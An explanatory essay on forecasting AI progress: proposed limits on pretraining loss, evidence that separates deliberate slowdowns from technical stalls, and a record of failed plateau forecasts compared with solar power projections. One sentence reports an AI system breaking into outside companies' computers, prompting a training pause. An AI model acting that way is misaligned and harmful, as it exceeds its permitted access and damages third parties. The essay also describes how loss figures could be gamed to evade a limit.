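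Capabilities might still keep rising. Lorica notes Anthropic's concerns that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the time to find better ways of training models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to produce an AI researcher better than any human. It still supports the limit as one part of a larger agreement.

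They also warn of an overhang, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but not used. When the limit ends, or one company breaks it, progress could quickly return close to the old trend. For example, if OpenAI's methods kept improving at a rate that would lower its loss by 0.156 a year, the first model after a one-year limit could lower the loss by that much at once. The chart would resemble OpenAI's flat loss before 2026 and the steep fall that followed.

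A limit would also make the loss figures less trustworthy. Companies now have a reason to report a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as cheating. If the loss stayed just above a limit, observers would need to check for manipulation before concluding anything about the technology.

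### Telling a chosen slowdown from a technical one

The simplest evidence is an announcement made in advance, but a developer whose training run had failed might prefer to describe the lost months as caution. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and reached a natural point to pause. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement.

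Pauses without dates are especially hard to interpret. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that after an AI system broke into outside companies' computers in July, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. Anthropic had also temporarily changed its pace before November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit working on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Predictable pauses would also make the data easier to interpret, because observers could account for them in advance.

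Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's explanation for its delay. If pretraining starts in January and the resulting model is no more than six weeks behind the old trend, the explanation will look accurate. Repeated postponements, or a model well below the trend despite normal training, would point to a technical problem. This check will be slow, because the model may not appear until mid-2027 or later.

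Data from inside companies could show sooner whether a slowdown is chosen or a method has reached its limit. The most useful data would be the loss of large runs compared with predictions from small ones. A company that chooses to train less often should still get the loss it predicts from each run, whereas large runs will miss their predictions if the method has reached its limit. Small experiments would also help, because researchers in a chosen slowdown should keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute, unless the agreement to slow down also restricts research.

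Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as employees, could check both. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making them a legal requirement and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Their main task is to assess safety, but they could also confirm when a training run started, how much compute it used and whether the result matched the company's prediction. Publishing just those three facts would let readers tell most pauses from most technical failures without revealing how the company trains its models.

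A slowdown can have both causes at once. A company that finds its next model would cost much more for a smaller gain might be more willing to accept a pause. The data would then be mixed, with some runs falling short of predictions and others never taking place.

| Data | If the slowdown is technical | If companies chose it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of large runs compared with predictions | Worse than predicted | As predicted, but with fewer or later runs | Developers and embedded evaluators |
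| Compute needed to reach a fixed loss in small experiments | Falls more slowly or stops falling | Keeps falling, unless the agreement covers research | Developers and embedded evaluators |
| Research compute | Keeps growing while each increase brings less | Grows more slowly or moves to safety work | Developers; outsiders can make rough estimates |
| Developers that did not agree to slow down | They slow down too | They keep their earlier pace, at least until they run out of leaders to learn from | Anyone who can test their models |
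| Progress after the delay ends | No catching up | A rapid return towards the old trend | Anyone, but only afterwards |

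## The record of plateau forecasts

Forecasters have often announced a slowdown before any data showed one. Most of the well-known forecasts of an AI plateau have failed so far, in a few recurring ways. Solar power is a useful comparison because yearly installations grew through almost two decades of low forecasts and then fell in 2026.

### Solar power

For years, the central scenario in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual World Energy Outlook assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares these scenarios with actual solar installations. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that yearly installations would stay close to their latest level. The next year, it raised the starting point to match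 the new data and projected another flat line.

The 2018 edition even forecast that annual installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world was then installing about 100 gigawatts (GW) a year. In 2025 it installed 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

In 2018 there was good evidence against the IEA's flat forecast. The cost of solar panels had fallen by 20–25% each time total production doubled. The world had about 500 GW installed, so 20 more years at 100 GW a year would have multiplied the total by five (2.3 doublings) and cut costs by 40–49%. Koomey asks why people wouldn't buy more panels as they got cheaper. The IEA seems to have treated policy as almost the only cause of growth, so constant policy meant constant installations. Koomey also suspects that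 its model capped the share of electricity that could come from sun and wind.

Researchers at LUT University in Finland, writing in pv magazine, reviewed the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and found that its projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate. Commercial forecasters, like the IEA, underestimated solar. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly installations to peak at 120–125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Installations in 2024 were about 595 GW.

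### One input taken for the whole

In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked how long the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing. OpenAI had found that this compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year.

Lohn and Musser measured compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the number of calculations a computer does in a day at a thousand trillion per second, and it cost about $450 on Google's chips. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, at a cost of at least $1.65 million. The trend in training compute implied a model of about a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of over $450 million. If the trend continued, one training run would cost more than the yearly output of the US economy by June 2026.

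If the price of compute had halved every two years, the date would have moved only to May 2027. Chip supply set an even earlier limit, because by the end of 2025 a single model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might have broken already.

They were right that the trend would not last. By their own figures, the most compute used to train a model rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, but GPT-3 in 2020 used only 600,000 times as much as the 2012 model. The record had doubled once in about two years, when it would have doubled seven times on the earlier trend. GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, used about 230,000 petaFLOPS-days by the usual outside estimate, roughly a twentieth of what it would have used had the trend continued. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern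 Compute* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the increase over 13 years at 350 million-fold, or about 4.5-fold a year.

Growth of 4.5-fold a year was still enough for large improvements. Lohn and Musser had not predicted a plateau in capabilities, and they expected better algorithms and hardware to make up for part of the lost growth in compute. But they expected researchers to turn from huge general models to specialised ones such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the leading companies kept building general models. Lohn and Musser also thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend $13 billion, the estimated cost of finding the Higgs boson, on training one model. The four largest cloud companies now have capital expenditure of about that much every week, although not for a single model.

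Compute is only one input to AI progress, so the end of the compute trend would not by itself have meant the end of progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute grows almost 16-fold a year if compute grows 4.5-fold, and sevenfold if compute growth drops to twofold. In logarithmic terms, the growth rate of compute falls by more than half, but that of effective compute falls by only 29%. The slowdown would be larger if researchers also needed the missing compute to improve their algorithms.

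Almost five years later, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) reached a similar conclusion in its third report, published on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University chaired the panel of 12 experts. According to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026), the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but thinks that new high-quality data is now running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

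OpenAI published the figures showing the steep fall in its pretraining loss twelve days after the report came out, so the panel could not have used them. The figures don't refute the panel's claim about data, because OpenAI may have found better ways to use the text it already had. Most of the largest cloud companies have negative free cash flow, which gives some support to the panel's claim about cost. But they are still borrowing and building, so compute, though expensive, is not yet unaffordable.

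It is too early to judge the panel's forecast. Even if scaling slows, the algorithms and longer reasoning that the panel expects could keep capabilities improving. The panel also warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

### A test's ceiling taken for the technology's

CSET returned to the subject in late 2023. Its *Summary of Scaling AI* said that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing, and that their training compute was growing less steeply than in the 2010s. The full paper estimated that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%. A model costing $1 billion would reach only about 80%, and one costing $1 trillion only 90%.

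These returns appear to diminish sharply partly because the scale ends at 100%. If we count failures instead, the first tenfold increase in spending removes 29% of them, and the second removes 20% of those left. The remaining thousandfold increase halves the failures, a reduction of about 21% for each factor of ten. So after the first step, each tenfold increase removes roughly the same share of the remaining failures. It may still not be worth the price, depending on how much a failure costs the user.

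The paper itself included a good reason not to treat these numbers as a limit. The best recorded pass rates were already higher, because people had found cleverer ways to use existing models. CSET concluded that researchers' ingenuity could outperform large investments, which described the next two years well. Its evidence about demand was weaker. Users preferred to download medium-sized models even when the same providers offered larger ones free, but people who run models on their own computers have reasons to choose small ones that don't apply to OpenAI's customers. OpenAI's research compute roughly tripled in 2025.

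### A gap between models taken for a stall

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that scaling laws were only observed regularities, and that larger models were already gaining less in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. His evidence was that GPT-3 and a few larger models wrote fluently but still made things up. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, in which a program works with explicit rules.

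The essay appeared 21 months after GPT-3 and a year before GPT-4. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 five months later, so the public record Marcus was judging was about to change. GPT-4 reasoned much better than GPT-3, and the models that followed were better still. But Marcus gave no date or measure, so nobody can score the forecast exactly.

Several of the essay's points have held up. Models still invent facts, and no theory guarantees that scaling laws will continue. The best models now do much of their work with ordinary programs that calculate, search or check proofs, which makes them hybrids in the broad sense Marcus had in mind. But these points concern reliability and method, and none implied that progress was about to stop.

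The same mistake was easy to make in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. It came 29 months after GPT-4, and its name invited comparison with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Wildeford's newsletter post *GPT-5* called the release "a small step for intelligence" and pointed out that o1 and o3, released in between, had already shocked people. GPT-5 scored only 2.9 points higher on the ECI than o3, which was less than four months older, a pace of about nine points a year. It scored 21 points higher than GPT-4o, which was 15 months older, or 17 points a year. The comparison with o3 therefore suggests a slowdown, even though GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o at a fast pace.

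OpenAI may also not have been trying to build the most capable model it could. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that the company wanted the smallest model that could match its competitors, which would be cheaper to run.

#### Greenblatt's revision

Ryan Greenblatt reacted more carefully in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* (2025), comparing the year's progress with expectations written down beforehand. Greenblatt had thought models could plausibly reach a time horizon of about eight hours by August if companies scaled up reinforcement learning and ran larger training runs well, but GPT-5 reached two and a quarter hours.

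But time horizons had still doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt took this as evidence that AI had not neared the top of an S-curve soon after GPT-4. Greenblatt therefore made only a small revision, lowering the probability of AI fully automating AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and the probability for 2033 from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt later said that GPT-5 had contributed little to the change.

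Greenblatt expected the length of tasks that models can do to double about every 170 days over the next two years, partly because the faster pace of 2025 might have been a one-time jump with o3. At that rate, models would be able to do tasks of two working weeks around the start of 2028. By November 2026 they could do tasks of one working week, so the doubling time since GPT-5 had been about 110 days, or 130 after adjusting for METR's change of tasks in January. At the current rate, models will reach two weeks in about March 2027, ten months ahead of Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt underestimated the pace, but planning around this forecast would still have left someone much better prepared than expecting progress to stall.

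### No allowance for a substitute method

The 2010 essay on speech recognition, the November 2024 reports on pretraining and the S-curve fitted in February 2026 were all based on real data. They failed as general forecasts because researchers found another method, or improved an old one, before the predicted limits could hold back the whole field.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) note in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a failed test shows only what a model could not do at the time, whereas an ability that one model has shown usually carries over to its successors. They say that since 2019 newer models have overcome such failures within months, but that this could stop.

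Allowing for substitutes is difficult because nobody can describe a method before someone has found it. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, a blog post from the months after GPT-5, quotes the investor Paul Graham as saying that people inside AI companies believe AGI requires several new discoveries, but expect those discoveries to come because earlier ones did.

Suppose the current method is certain to reach its limit, and a replacement has a 70% chance of arriving in time. The chance of a slowdown is then 30%, whereas a forecaster who ignored replacements would put it at 100%. But the chance of getting past four such limits in a row is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. Past discoveries are therefore a reason to doubt that any particular limit will stop progress, but not to expect progress to continue through all of them.

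### Forecasts that were simply too low

Some forecasters expected no plateau and still underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

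In February, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, half of the forecast increase had taken weeks instead of most of a year. Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The revised guess now looks too high. The best models reached about 40 hours in November, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months they would reach about 52 hours by the end of December. That is above Cotra's original range but only about half the revised guess. The January forecast's median of 24 hours would be too low by about four months of progress. METR's change of tasks makes this comparison rough, but it suggests that Cotra raised the forecast too much in response to one noisy estimate.

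Groups of forecasters have made much larger errors. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems. The median forecast for the best score in June 2022 was about 13%, but the actual score was about 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, expected it in 2035. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

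### Why the next alarm could still be right

Failed forecasts of a slowdown can be a reason to stop listening to a forecaster, but they are weak evidence about whether AI will slow. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of slowing in any given year, and that someone warns of a slowdown every year regardless. The warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they provide no evidence about whether one is coming. After ten false alarms, the chance of a slowdown in the next year is still 10%.

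We should sometimes expect false alarms even when a limit is real. Suppose companies could afford to spend 1,000 times as much on compute as they do now, and their spending triples every year. They would reach the limit in a little over six years. Someone who warned each year that it was less than a year away would be wrong six times and right the seventh, using the same argument each time. The cost argument in *AI and Compute* similarly becomes stronger as spending rises, and may well prove right between about 2028 and 2031.

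The forecasts in this section are also not a fair sample, because people tend to remember the alarms that were spectacularly wrong. Forecasters have missed real stalls too. Intel, for example, did not foresee that clock speeds would stop rising. Nobody has collected enough forecasts of both kinds to estimate how often an alarm about AI should be right.

Solar power shows how distrust of plateau forecasts can lead people to dismiss one that deserves attention. In October 2025 the IEA forecast that yearly installations would fall slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). An observer who knew the IEA's record could easily have ignored this forecast. Two months later the research firm BloombergNEF also predicted a small fall, to 649 GW in 2026, which would be the first in records going back to 2000, as Energy Connects' *Global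 Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025) reported.

Both forecasts were too optimistic. In August 2026, BloombergNEF still expected 649 GW of new solar for the year, but by 30 November it had cut the figure to 556 GW, 15% less than its total for 2025, according to Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026). The LUT University researchers, who had criticised the IEA for forecasting too low, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030, but BloombergNEF now expects 658 GW in 2030.

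The new warnings rested on better evidence than the earlier flat forecasts. In June 2025 China had replaced guaranteed prices for new solar power with competitive auctions, and midday electricity prices had collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar. Grid operators in several countries were switching panels off more often because their grids couldn't use the power. Growth in installations had already dropped from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. The IEA may have been right that power grids would limit solar, but the limit took effect at more than six times the level in its 2018 scenario.

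The Norwegian article *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA now expects 547 GW of new solar installations in 2026 and renewed growth from 2027. The IEA forecasts 632 GW for 2030, almost exactly its figure for 2025. It is again predicting that installations will level off, this time after they have fallen.
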